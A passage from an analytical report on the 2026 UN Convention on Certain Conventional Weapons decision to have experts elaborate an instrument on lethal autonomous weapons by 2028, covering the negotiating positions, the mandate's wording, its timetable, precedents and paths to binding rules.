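The accounts differ more over the United States. Løvold's headline blames the United States and Russia equally. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Guardian's diplomatic sources accused Russia of bad faith but said that American delegates had been looking for a path to consensus. Reuters wrote that Russia's opposition had weakened the outcome. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also blames Russia for the failure to start formal negotiations.

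The drafts suggest that the American and Russian objections mattered at different stages. The United States wanted a non-binding text, and each change between Friday night and two o'clock moved the mandate closer to permitting one. By then it had less to object to, even if it still disliked the word "negotiate". Russia had not wanted the experts to draft an instrument at all, so it had reason to keep objecting. If so, the United States did more to remove the protocol and Russia did more to remove the negotiations, though no published statement confirms this.

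Other governments may also have helped to remove the protocol. The Guardian reported that Britain, France, Germany and others were also arguing for a non-binding agreement. If that is right, the overnight concessions suited more governments than the two holdouts, and some governments in the majority that looked solid at midweek were willing to accept an agreement without binding force.

Of the two men running the talks, Schialer wrote the draft that everyone amended, and Thöni presided over the conference and announced the result. Løvold does not say who wrote the later versions shown on the screen.

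### One decision with two dates

The UN's *Session Program* (2026) scheduled the conference for 16 to 20 November, with a session on the Friday from 10:00 to 13:00, but the states did not finish until early Saturday morning. Reuters reported that the talks concluded after 4 a.m. (0300 GMT), and the Guardian put the end just before 5. These times are compatible, and both are later than Løvold's 3:30 draft.

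The UN's final document nevertheless gives 20 November as the closing date. Diplomatic conferences that overrun often keep the scheduled date in their documents, a custom known as "stopping the clock". 日本時事新聞 also dates the decision to 20 November, while most Western reports date the same decision to 21 November.

The states adopted the decision by consensus. Because no state objected, they could do so without an agenda or confirmed rules of procedure. Russia's refusal on Monday had prevented the conference from following its normal programme, but on Saturday Russia joined a decision it could accept.

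Reports from Friday are unreliable on the outcome because the main concessions came later. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026), published at 16:03 Geneva time, described talks still under way. Fifteen minutes later, EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reported that the conference had ended with its mandate unresolved, but delegates went on negotiating for about twelve more hours.

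## What the adopted decision says

The decision is in the conference's final document, which the UN disarmament office posted in a version marked "as adopted" and will issue as CCW/CONF.VII/11. States amended the document orally before adopting it, so drafts from that week may not match its wording. 日本時事新聞 published the fullest summary, working from the posted version, but it is in Japanese, so the exact English of a clause has to come from the official text. The document also records that states left out the opening part of their final declaration because they could not agree on it, but it does not name the countries that objected or give their reasons.

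The decision is an instruction from the states parties to the expert group. It puts no new limits on the weapons governments develop, buy or use in the meantime.

### The task

States told the group to develop an instrument by consensus, but did not decide in advance what kind of instrument it would be. The instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of international humanitarian law that apply to lethal autonomous weapons systems, and to specify how to implement them.

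Distinction is one such principle. Applying it to a munition like the Harpy might mean testing whether the sensor can distinguish an airport's radar from an air-defence radar, and then limiting where and when the weapon may search.

This description of the task suits governments that see no need for new law, because only existing law applies to weapons today. Existing law doesn't include the ban the ICRC wants on using autonomous weapons to target people, but the wording doesn't rule one out. A new protocol would become part of humanitarian law for the states that joined it, as the laser protocol did. States also separately asked the experts whether the law needs to develop.

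The reference to humanitarian law may also narrow the talks, because a delegation that wants to keep policing out of the instrument can now cite the wording of the task. The ICRC has warned that police forces could acquire these weapons, which is mainly a concern under human rights law. The September elements use a broader phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", which leaves some room for human rights law, at least in wartime.

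### Existing law, practical measures and new rules

States asked the experts to consider how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, what measures would help states carry out that law, and whether the law needs codifying and developing.

Nobody in Geneva disputes that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but governments have not agreed how it applies. Suppose a commander launches a munition at noon and it strikes at five. On one reading of the proportionality rule, the commander can weigh the expected civilian harm at noon, for all the places and times at which the munition might strike. On another, someone has to repeat the assessment during the flight. Only the second reading requires the weapon to have a communications link that works for five hours. The United States said in September that the experts had run out of time for such questions, so on this point the decision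 gives it something it had asked for.

Practical measures should be the easiest part, because a government can accept testing, training or a limit on search time as good practice without conceding that the law requires it. The experts still have plenty to do on these measures. France said in September that they had yet to work out the technical side of tests and evaluations.

The question about codifying and developing the law is another form of the main dispute. Codifying means writing down more precisely the rules that states already accept as law, and developing means adding to them. A ban on weapons whose effects nobody can limit would codify existing law, because the 1977 protocol already prohibits attacks with them, while a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would develop the law. The rule on effects that users cannot "anticipate", which the experts cut in September, falls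 somewhere between the two, and this is partly why governments could not agree on it.

States asked whether new law is needed, so a government can answer no, as the United States had already done in its November paper. Treaty supporters therefore got new law onto the experts' agenda without any commitment to write it.

The experts could also codify existing law without developing it. That would disappoint campaigners, but a binding restatement of existing rules would still have some use. Turkey, for example, has not joined the 1977 protocol and resists language borrowed from it. If Turkey joined a CCW protocol containing similar rules, it would have a treaty obligation to the other parties to follow them, and its lawyers would have less room to dispute exactly what customary law requires.

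### The September elements

The conference endorsed the elements that the experts had adopted on 4 September, and the group is to build the instrument from them. Endorsement did not make them law. It mainly affects bargaining, because all the states parties could have objected to these paragraphs in the expert group and again at the conference, and none did. A delegation that wants to reopen the description of the weapons in paragraph 25 will have to explain what has changed.

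Governments will probably disagree about whether the elements are a minimum or a maximum. Austria and Brazil regretted the cuts made in early September and are likely to ask for some of those provisions back. Other delegations can reply that the conference endorsed the shorter text. The endorsement doesn't settle the matter, because the group can still add or remove any provision, but only if nobody objects.

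The elements will also need redrafting, because governments accepted them while their legal status was undecided. A paragraph that governments accepted easily in September could become contentious again once it is part of a draft protocol.

### A recommendation on legal form

The experts' report must contain a recommendation on the legal nature and form of the instrument, including whether states parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. In the 2023 mandate, the existing protocols were only an example for the experts to take into account.

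The Swiss foreign ministry was more hopeful. *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (Corriere del Ticino, 2026) summarises the ministry's statement as saying that the instrument's legal form will become clear at the end of the negotiations. It may not, because the experts only recommend a form and the states parties decide. The experts also adopt their report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol, and Austria or Brazil can block one for a political declaration.

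If no government changes its position, the experts could fail to agree on a recommendation or present a list of options as one. Neither would be new for this group, which listed four options in 2018 and made no recommendation on its future mandate in 2021. The new requirement still has some force, because the chair will have to put the question to the group and governments will have to answer it.

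The published terms do not require the experts to wait until the end to address whether the instrument will be legally binding. There is a good argument for raising the question early, since the dispute over "shall" and "should" has already led the group to drop its paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. The experts will face the same choice of verb in almost every paragraph until they know the answer.

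Starting with the instrument's form could also use up the first session on positions everyone already knows. The chair might instead put both verbs in brackets and let the group choose later. That would work for a rule on training, where only the verb differs, but not where governments disagree about whether a duty already exists, because those that think it does will object to "should" even in brackets.

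### Calendar and cost

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–5 March 2027 | First session of the expert group |
| 30 August–3 September 2027 | Second session |
| 10–12 November 2027 | Annual meeting of states parties, where the group's chair reports on progress |
| 2028 | Ten more days of expert meetings |
| 2028 annual meeting | The group submits its report, with the recommendation on legal form |
| 2031 | Eighth Review Conference |

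The decision combines two of the rival proposals from the autumn. The 2028 deadline comes from Schialer's October draft, which Løvold reported on, and the ten days a year come from the United States' proposal. Together they give the experts twenty days, fewer than any of the rival proposals, which ranged from twenty-five to thirty.

In den Bosch counted a five-day session as 30 hours of meetings, which gives about 120 hours for the whole instrument, compared with the roughly 180 hours the group spent on the elements. Governments can add informal consultations, as they did in August 2026, but small delegations find those harder to attend, so larger delegations do more of the drafting.

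The UN estimates that ten days of meetings will cost $348,700, or about $35,000 a day. At that rate, the five extra days a year in Schialer's draft would have cost roughly $175,000, shared among 128 states. This is a small sum for most governments, so cost alone can hardly explain why they settled on ten days. But the CCW does have trouble collecting money. According to the United Nations report of its 2025 annual meeting, the meeting scheduled the 2026 sessions "subject to available resources" and recalled an earlier appeal to states to pay what they owe.

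States also agreed to add one full-time post to the Implementation Support Unit, the small staff that services the convention, to handle the extra work.

Half of the experts' meeting time has no published dates yet. The 2025 annual meeting set the dates for 2026, so the November 2027 meeting will probably set those for 2028. It also works by consensus, so a state that wanted to slow the group down could delay that decision. Russia used a similar tactic in November 2026, when it prevented two CCW meetings from adopting agendas. However, the 2025 meeting set the next year's dates even though it lasted only 31 minutes.

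Procedure could also cause trouble in March 2027. Under the 2023 mandate, the group used the rules of procedure of the Sixth Review Conference, with the necessary changes. It cannot use the Seventh's, because that conference never adopted any. The obvious solution would be to reuse the Sixth's rules, but the rules that Russia refused to confirm in November were also old ones. In 2022 the group took until July to adopt an agenda, and a similar delay in 2027 would use up a quarter of its time.

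### Compared with the 2023 mandate

| | 2023 mandate | 2026 mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "further consider and formulate" | "elaborate" |
| Product | "a set of elements of an instrument" and other possible measures | An instrument |
| Legal nature | Not prejudged | Not prejudged |
| Recommendation on legal form | Not required | Required |
| How the group decides | By consensus | By consensus |
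| Meetings | 10 days a year for three years | 10 days a year for two years |
| Final report due | Seventh Review Conference, 2026 | Annual meeting, 2028 |

In den Bosch called the 2023 mandate "a carefully crafted formula" in a briefing published by the Government of the Netherlands. The adopted decision keeps that mandate's central compromise, so governments that want a treaty and those that do not will again work on the same text by consensus.

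The change from elements to an instrument is more than a change of label. A set of elements can have gaps, and the experts could drop a difficult paragraph, as they often did, without making the rest useless. An instrument has to stand on its own. Its readers need to know whom it addresses, how a government joins or endorses it, and whether governments will meet to review it. Some of those provisions depend on whether the text is a treaty, which gives the experts a practical reason to settle the form. (The reason is weaker than it would be for a separate treaty, because the CCW already has rules on how a protocol takes effect.)

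Under the new wording, in den Bosch's successor as chair also won't be able to tell delegates that the group is not writing a binding instrument, since it may be writing one. In den Bosch opened the last session by telling delegates that their task was to formulate elements, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a UN (2026) transcript. When Turkey raised concerns about new obligations later that week, he could answer that the group was not writing a binding instrument.

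The 2023 mandate also set a preferred deadline, which the experts missed by eight months. The new mandate is a year shorter, and states can extend it if nobody objects.

### Whether "elaborate" differs from "negotiate"

In law, "elaborate" and "negotiate" differ very little. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the main rules on how states make treaties, defines a "negotiating State" as one that took part in drawing up and adopting the text. The equally official French version uses *élaboration* for "drawing up". A state that helps to elaborate a treaty and then adopts it has therefore negotiated it under that definition.

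The UN General Assembly used the word similarly in 2019 when, on a Russian proposal, it set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. Governments negotiated that text as they would any other treaty, and the Assembly adopted it in December 2024. Russia therefore knows that a mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a binding treaty. Unlike the 2019 resolution, however, the CCW decision specifies only an instrument, not a convention.

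Even if the decision had used the word "negotiate", it would have placed little legal duty on governments. States can bind themselves by treaty to negotiate in good faith, as they did on nuclear disarmament in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the CCW decision is only a work plan for a group of experts. Even a treaty duty to negotiate does not normally require states to reach an agreement.

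The political difference is larger, and governments had been treating "elaborate" and "negotiate" as separate stages for some time. In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", which put negotiation in a later phase. Agreeing to negotiate signals that a government expects a deal and is prepared to make concessions, while a government that agrees to elaborate can send the same officials to the same meetings and describe them at home as technical work.

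Even supporters of the conference describe its decision in different ways. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the Swiss foreign ministry's English press release, in which the ministry welcomed "a mandate to begin drafting an instrument". The Italian summary of the ministry's statement refers to "negotiations". The ICRC (2026), by contrast, regretted that states had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Each description is defensible, because the experts will draft text, drafting by consensus involves negotiation, and no government has promised that the negotiation will end in a treaty.

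The group's 2021 mandate also used the verb "elaborate", and led only to the brief report of 2022, because the group lost much of that year to a dispute over its agenda. Still, the 2022 session shows that "elaborate" puts no real pressure on a reluctant government. "Negotiate" might have added some, mostly by making it more embarrassing to refuse to bargain.

### Thöni's description of the task

After the conference, Thöni told the news agency AFP that the talks would have to specify which weapons "can be prohibited" under humanitarian law and which are not prohibited but can be regulated, according to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026), an agency report in French. This is the two-tier approach. But the negotiators had removed the phrase "including prohibitions and restrictions" from the draft a few hours earlier, so his description is only one possible reading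 of the task.

Nothing in the decision prevents the experts from doing what he described. When they work out how existing law applies, they could identify weapons it already forbids. The practical measures could become the regulations for other weapons. If the experts found that the law needed developing, they could propose new prohibitions.

The decision also does not require the experts to sort weapons into two groups. They could write about distinction, proportionality, testing and training without calling any weapon unlawful, and they would still have specified how the law applies and how to carry it out. The United States could accept a text like that. The ICRC thinks the experts did something similar in September. In a paper for the conference, it complained that they had restated general principles and could not agree on the content of prohibitions or restrictions.

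The sorting is also legally difficult. Humanitarian law bans few weapons outright and mostly governs how people use them. A munition that attacks any vehicle it finds might be lawful over desert where only an enemy armoured column is moving, but unlawful over a motorway. If the experts look only at existing law, they will conclude that the legality of most autonomous weapons depends on the circumstances. They would place very few systems in the prohibited group, perhaps only those so unpredictable that nobody could direct them at a military target anywhere.

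Thöni's wording is ambiguous on this point. Weapons that "can be prohibited" might be weapons that states could choose to ban, which would allow for new rules. But he contrasted them with weapons that "are not prohibited", which suggests that existing law determines which weapons belong in each group. He had good reason to leave this unclear, having just got Russia and Austria to accept the same sentence. His summary is best read as the result he hopes for, not as a term of the mandate.

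### What "by 2028" means

The decision sets no date by which rules must exist, but it does commit the experts to submitting a report to the 2028 annual meeting. The Luxembourg news site Chronicle.lu ran a Reuters report under the headline "States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028", where the word "aiming" is important because 2028 is not a deadline for rules. The New Indian Express was closer when it reported that countries had agreed to "open a path" towards an agreement.

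The experts are supposed to have an instrument ready by then. The states parties could adopt it at that same meeting, amend it, send it back for more work or take note of it. If the experts cannot agree on a text, they will have failed in their task, but no state will have broken a legal duty. The states parties will then have to decide what happens next.

Like the adopted decision, Schialer's draft set a 2028 deadline and did not promise that rules would be in force by then. It called for a draft protocol, which states would still have had to adopt and then join. But delegates to the 2028 meeting would have known to expect a draft treaty. Under the adopted decision, they may receive a draft protocol, a political declaration, or a text whose form the experts could not agree on.

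## Whether the outcome was progress or delay

After the final session, Thöni told reporters that the deal was a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament, The News International reported. Stop Killer Robots called it a watered-down mandate that did not really open the way to a treaty, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), and Human Rights Watch found it disappointing. The two sides disagree mainly about what the experts are likely to produce by 2028 and how much harm the weapons could do before then, rather than about what the text says.

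### What the deal's defenders can claim

Thöni also said the outcome showed that "multilateral diplomacy can still deliver concrete results". "Concrete" is generous, because the decision is only to develop an instrument and does not require any government to change how it buys or uses weapons.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, took the more modest view that a binding instrument remains possible. She is right, but one was already possible before the conference, because the CCW's members can adopt a protocol at any annual meeting if nobody objects, and the 2023 mandate did not rule one out.

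Treaty supporters gained a deadline. In Geo News' report, a diplomat who had attended the talks said that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate". The short mandate matters more than the possibility of a protocol. The United States had asked for five years to work on a text that would have been non-binding from the start.

Another diplomat, from a country that wants new law, told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The worse outcome may have been no agreement at all. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because, according to a Brazilian diplomat, they feared leaving empty-handed.

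Some treaty supporters might have preferred a clean failure, which could have pushed the majority to negotiate elsewhere, to a weak mandate that gives hesitant governments a reason to wait. Events since 2021 give some grounds for doubting that failure would have had this effect. After the Sixth Review Conference, UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the work of the UN, wrote that the new mandate "falls shockingly short" of what the world needed. It thought an outside process was now likely and looked like the only way forward. Five years later, no such negotiations had begun. This is weak evidence, though, because the 2021 mandate also gave governments a reason to wait.

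UNA-UK also complained in 2021 that states would go on meeting without a specific goal. The 2026 mandate is a small advance for five years of work, but that complaint no longer quite applies, because the experts now have something specific to write. 日本時事新聞 also judged it a step forward from the 2023 mandate.

The more substantial argument for the deal is that it keeps the main military powers in the talks. The United States said in 2025 that the expert group was "the best forum for multilateral work" on these weapons, and it has now joined a decision to write an instrument there. 日本時事新聞 explains why this matters to a country like Japan. Russia and North Korea voted against the October call for negotiations, and China abstained. If none of them joined a protocol, it would restrict Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons alone. (Consensus in Geneva does nothing about North Korea, which has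 not joined the CCW.)

But ten years of talks have not brought the reluctant governments steadily closer to a treaty. India has dropped its opposition in the General Assembly, while the United States has gone from voting yes to voting no. The argument is therefore strongest for a non-binding text. Guidelines that American, Chinese and Russian forces followed might spare more civilians than a protocol that none of the three countries had joined, though it is far from clear that the forces would follow them.

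### What the critics say

In a statement on 21 November, the day the conference ended, the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and again asked for a two-tier treaty, according to a summary in 日本時事新聞. It also described the overwhelming support for negotiations as a strong signal.

Three days later the ICRC's president raised the subject at the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto. Spoljaric (2026) said in *ICRC president* that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

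The ICRC had told governments in August that the draft elements were a "strong and sufficient basis" for acting, and it said much the same after the September cuts. If it was right, the experts are about to spend two years without a clear aim on work that was ready for negotiators. That criticism is only partly fair, because the elements still leave open whether "the tanks in that valley" counts as a specific target, and somebody has to settle that under any mandate.

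The statement also pointed to signs that AI can act outside the control of the people who develop or use it. That seems a better argument about future weapons than current ones. The software on today's attack drones mostly recognises shapes in a camera image, and the usual worry is that it will mistake a tractor for a tank.

In a statement that Løvold quotes, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute blamed the consensus rule for "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, called the outcome a "damp squib" that threatens human control and human life. She said it also raised doubts about whether the current negotiating framework is viable.

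"Empty" goes too far, since the experts have to recommend a legal form. Schwarz's first charge is also hard to sustain against a decision that doesn't change the law. But both are right about the consensus rule, and the problem extends beyond Russia. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United States had also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc. Any one of these governments, or Russia, could block a protocol in 2028.

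Some of the seven probably wouldn't block a protocol. Britain or Japan might dislike one and still let it pass, particularly if the United States did not object. But a protocol needs all seven to support it or stay silent, and it is hard to see what would persuade Russia to do either within two years.

### Autonomous weapons in current use

Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk", and other rights groups warned that technology could now overtake diplomacy. How serious the risk is depends on how far the weapons have already spread, and public evidence of that spread is patchier than the groups' statements suggest.

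In August the UN and the ICRC jointly said that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) referred to "growing reports" that armies are deploying autonomous weapons on the battlefield. But at a press conference in Geneva before the Review Conference, the UN and the ICRC could not confirm whether anyone had ever used such weapons, according to the Swiss public broadcaster Swissinfo.

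The uncertainty is partly due to people using the term "autonomous weapon" differently. The ICRC's plain description covers the Phalanx, which navies have had since 1980, but the uncertainty is about newer weapons that search for vehicles or people over a wide area. Their use is also hard to prove, because an attack drone usually destroys its computer when it explodes, and video of a strike looks much the same whether a pilot or software chose the target.

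Most of the AI on Ukrainian attack drones only guides the final approach. A pilot flies the drone over a video link until a target comes into view, then marks the target on the screen. The software then tracks the target and steers towards it, so the drone can finish the attack even if Russian jamming cuts the link. The experts' description would normally exclude such a system, because a person has chosen the target and, to within seconds, the time of the attack. KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* calls Ukraine's drones "semiautonomous" and adds that the Ukrainian government declined to comment.

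One Ukrainian operation may have gone further. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. The service later said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads went off automatically at the assigned target. This account comes from the attacker, which had an interest in advertising its technology, and it is unclear how many drones "some" refers to. It is also unclear whether the software picked out an aircraft or only completed an attack on one that planners had already picked, though the words "assigned target" suggest the latter.

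The evidence for autonomous search is stronger for Russian drones. According to data cited by KSL, Russia had sent some 3,000 Veter drones, which can detect and attack targets autonomously, to Ukraine. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of another Russian attack drone, the V2U. The agency said the drone had a small onboard computer with an Nvidia processor and could search for and select targets by itself.

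Physical components are better evidence than a manufacturer's brochure, though the agency belongs to a country at war with Russia. The components show what a drone might be able to do, but not what happened on a given flight. The figure of 3,000 is similarly limited because it is a count of drones, not of attacks without a pilot, and a Russian crew with a V2U could still choose every target by hand.

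The experts' description in paragraph 25 depends mostly on what a system can do, however rarely its crew uses the function. If the Ukrainian analysis is right, Russia already has a weapon of the kind the experts are supposed to write rules for, even if no one can prove that it has killed on its own.

The best-known examples from the Middle East are a different kind of system, software that recommends targets. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes took about 20 seconds to approve a name. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Israel's mission in Geneva told reporters in 2025 that the country uses data technologies in full accordance with international law, according to KSL.

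Whichever account of Lavender is right, people still decide on each strike, though perhaps carelessly. The same applies to the reported American use of AI to identify targets in the Middle East. Swissinfo points out that this use does not rule out human control.

Campaigners often cite both kinds of system together. In its August briefing for governments, Stop Killer Robots lists, one after another, press articles on Ukraine's AI drones, American use of AI to speed up operations against Iran, and Lavender. UN Geneva (2025) similarly reported that evidence of AI-enabled targeting on the battlefield was making calls for rules on autonomous weapons more urgent.

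An instrument that follows the September elements would probably not cover Lavender, even if it were adopted tomorrow, so Lavender is not an example of harm caused by the delay in Geneva. Campaigners who want limits on such software need a different text, or a much broader one. Lavender is still reasonably linked to autonomous weapons, because an army that approves a machine's suggestions in 20 seconds has shown that it values speed over checking, and it may soon be tempted to drop the approval.

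The cases from Ukraine and Russia show that armies have fielded drones that can finish an attack alone, and probably some that can start one, but nobody outside those armies knows how often they do. This evidence doesn't establish that "killer robots are already here", but waiting is still risky because a software update can turn the first kind of drone into the second.

### What two more years cost

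The table below gives a first estimate based on the dates. It assumes that a treaty needs three years to take effect, as the CCW's 2003 protocol did. It also assumes that, if the experts fail, states begin new treaty talks in January 2029 and finish in 15 months, which Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch considers enough.

| Route | Text adopted | Rules take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-state plan (not adopted) | Late 2027 | Late 2030 |
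| Schialer's plan (not adopted) | Late 2028 | Late 2031 |
| New mandate leads to a protocol | Late 2028 | Late 2031 |
| New mandate leads to a political text | Late 2028 | When each government applies it |
| New mandate fails and treaty talks follow | Spring 2030 | Spring 2033 |

If the experts produce a protocol on time, it will come one year later than under the seven-state plan and no later than under Schialer's, which had the support of a clear majority early in the week. "Delay" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what treaty supporters lost overnight, because the deal kept Schialer's date but removed most of the assurance that a treaty would be ready by then.

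A lost year would also do little direct harm in the current wars. Russia, Israel and the United States voted against even the October call for negotiations and are unlikely to join a protocol soon. Ukraine abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution and is fighting a much larger army. A protocol in force in 2030 would probably not bind the forces whose drones and targeting software have caused the most concern.

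The year matters more for armies that have yet to decide what to buy. If a European government orders several thousand loitering munitions in 2027 and expects a rule that users must be able to deactivate them, it can ask for a two-way radio link or a self-destruct timer from the start. If the rule comes after delivery, the government has to refit the munitions, scrap them or argue for an exception. Delay is most expensive where a rule would affect hardware, because software limits on the search area are cheaper to add later.

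Institutions also get harder to change. Stanciuc notes that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. By the 2028 meeting, the command will have had two years to write doctrine and sign contracts, and allies will have begun to build systems compatible with its own. The CCW had more trouble with landmines than with blinding lasers for this reason.

Waiting could help the experts write better rules on testing, because two more years of war in Ukraine would show which systems misidentify targets and which limits soldiers can accept. But governments would have to share what they learn in Geneva, and armies at war have good reasons not to tell their enemies how their drones fail.

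If the instrument is not binding, the two years spent developing it may delay a treaty among willing countries. That treaty would take effect in 2033 instead of 2031 if governments waited for the experts to finish before starting, though they don't have to wait. During that delay, many countries that wanted legal limits would have only guidelines, and no partner could hold them to more. The two years did not delay a treaty that the United States and Russia would join, because none was on offer in November.

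The guidelines might make up for some of this. If the United States applied them from 2028, they would reach a major producer's forces three years before any CCW protocol was likely to take effect, and a year before the first version in the American plan. For a weapon that misidentifies vehicles, a testing standard that the producer follows is more useful than a prohibition it has rejected. If the United States or Russia refuses even guidelines, or signs and ignores them, the majority will have achieved very little in two years.

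The majority could also shrink in the meantime, because governments that buy many autonomous drones may become less supportive of a treaty. Treaty supporters might hope that the United States, which voted yes under its previous administration, will move back towards their position. But unless states extend the mandate, the present administration will decide the US position on legal form, because the CCW's annual meeting usually takes place in November and the next president takes office in January 2029.

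The experts could also produce something in between. According to Stanciuc, France called during the conference for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" in place of a binding protocol. A hybrid may be the only kind of binding text with a chance of consensus. How much was lost by taking two years would then depend on which rules were binding. Guidance on software testing could be voluntary and still work nearly as well, but a voluntary ban on weapons that target people would lose most of its point, because the governments most likely to build such weapons could decline to follow it.

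## How binding rules could still follow, inside or outside the convention

Treaty supporters can still get binding rules in several ways. The experts could draft a protocol that no CCW member blocks, or a majority of members could call a special conference under Article 8 of the convention. Willing states could also write a separate treaty, on their own or through the UN General Assembly. The November decision does not prevent governments from trying more than one of these at once.

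| Route | What starts it | Where one state can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol under the 2026 mandate | Already under way | In the expert group, and again when the states parties decide |
| Protocol from an Article 8 conference | Agreement of 65 of the 128 states parties | At the conference, if it works by consensus |
| Treaty among willing states | An invitation from a few governments | Nowhere |
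| Treaty through the General Assembly | A vote in the Assembly | Nowhere, if the negotiating conference can vote |

### A protocol under the new mandate

If the experts finish a draft protocol in September 2028, a single objection in the group could keep it from recommending the draft. The states parties could still adopt the protocol, because the convention doesn't require a recommendation from the experts. But the same governments sit in both bodies, and one that objected in September would probably object again in November.

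Suppose nobody objects and the annual meeting, whose date states have not yet set, adopts the protocol on 15 November 2028. After that, no state can block it. Under Article 5 in the United Nations text of the convention, a protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have notified their consent to be bound, so the timing depends on how fast governments ratify.

| Pace of ratification | Twentieth consent | Protocol in force |
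|---|---|---|
| Twenty states consent on the day of adoption | 15 November 2028 | 15 May 2029 |
| As fast as the 1997 landmine treaty | By November 2029 | By May 2030 |
| As slow as the CCW's 2003 protocol | May 2031 | November 2031 |

May 2029 is the earliest date the convention allows, but it isn't realistic, since many governments need their parliament's approval. The landmine treaty, which received 40 ratifications within a year of its adoption, is a better guide to what a determined campaign can do. The 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war had only three consents after eleven months, from Sweden, Lithuania and Sierra Leone, according to *A new protocol on explosive remnants of war*, a history by Maresca, a legal adviser at the ICRC.

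The protocol would at first bind only those twenty states. It would bind each later member six months after that state consented. If none of the first twenty had autonomous weapons, the protocol could enter into force without changing how any war is fought.

Løvold wrote after the conference that the outcome gives the United States and Russia each a veto over any future move towards binding rules in the CCW. They do have that veto until an instrument is adopted. If one of them uses it in 2028, the states parties could give the expert group more time, but that would also require consensus, and without consensus the group would have no mandate.

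### The precedent of explosive remnants of war

The 2003 protocol is the best evidence that an open mandate can end in binding rules. In December 2002 the CCW's members told an expert group to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded and abandoned munitions, but disagreed from the start about what that word meant.

The United States told the meeting that the mandate to negotiate on explosive remnants of war did not prejudge whether the result would be legally binding, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 2nd Meeting* (2003). The same afternoon, a campaigner speaking for 33 organisations welcomed the agreement to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Agree to Negotiate on Explosive Remnants of War* reported that the United States took "instrument" to mean a non-binding text, while other countries said they had agreed to negotiate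 a protocol. The UN Information Service shared the other countries' reading and announced talks on a "legally binding instrument" in its press release.

The question stayed open until the last negotiating session, in November 2003. Maresca recounts that the United States had favoured a political text because states could conclude one more quickly, while nearly everyone else wanted a protocol. The United States agreed to a protocol after several amendments to key provisions, and became a party in 2009.

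So a government that reads "instrument" as "non-binding" can change its mind, even late in the process. But the 2002 mandate included the word "negotiate", which the 2026 mandate lacks. The United States was also nearly alone in its reservations then, whereas in November 2026 Russia opposed any negotiations and several American allies reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement.

The subject was also easier, because the protocol deals with clearing up after a war and doesn't ban or restrict any weapon. Switzerland had proposed requiring cluster munitions to carry self-destruct devices, and the ICRC wanted to prohibit use of the munitions against military targets in or near concentrations of civilians. China, Russia and Pakistan worried about the cost of changing their stocks. Russia and the United States argued that the existing law on targeting was adequate. The states parties left both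 proposals out of the negotiations.

Human Rights Watch (2003) welcomed the protocol but expressed "dismay at the weakness of the instrument". In *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a policy brief from a peace research institute in Hamburg, Rosert (2021) also calls it fairly weak, because it makes the country where the munitions lie responsible for clearing them, while the country that fired them only has to assist.

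The talks on anti-vehicle mines, which CCW experts held alongside those on explosive remnants, are a less encouraging precedent. The United States and Denmark wanted a binding protocol, but China, India, Pakistan and Russia opposed it. After years of talks, the 2006 Review Conference ended without one. According to the UN record of the conference, states had adopted no text on the subject apart from a single decision.

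Armies gave up little by agreeing in the 2003 protocol to help clear old shells, but new rules on anti-vehicle mines would have forced some of them to alter or scrap weapons they relied on. In the current talks, an instrument on testing, training and legal reviews would resemble the 2003 protocol, and the United States might accept it in binding form. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be much more like the proposal on anti-vehicle mines.

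### A conference under Article 8

Any state party can propose a new protocol by writing to the UN Secretary-General, who looks after the treaty. The Secretary-General must then ask all the other parties whether to hold a conference on it. If a majority agree, the Secretary-General must "promptly" convene one and invite every state in the world. The article sets no deadline for replies. Not replying does not count as agreeing, so supporters need 65 positive replies.

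No single state can prevent such a conference from meeting. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots recommended this route to governments in case the Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations. There appears to be enough support, but by a small margin. In its August briefing, the campaign counted 66 states parties that were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, one more than the 65 needed, and its monitors counted 70 after the experts' last session. Some of those states had not endorsed a treaty, so supporters could fall short if a few changed their minds.

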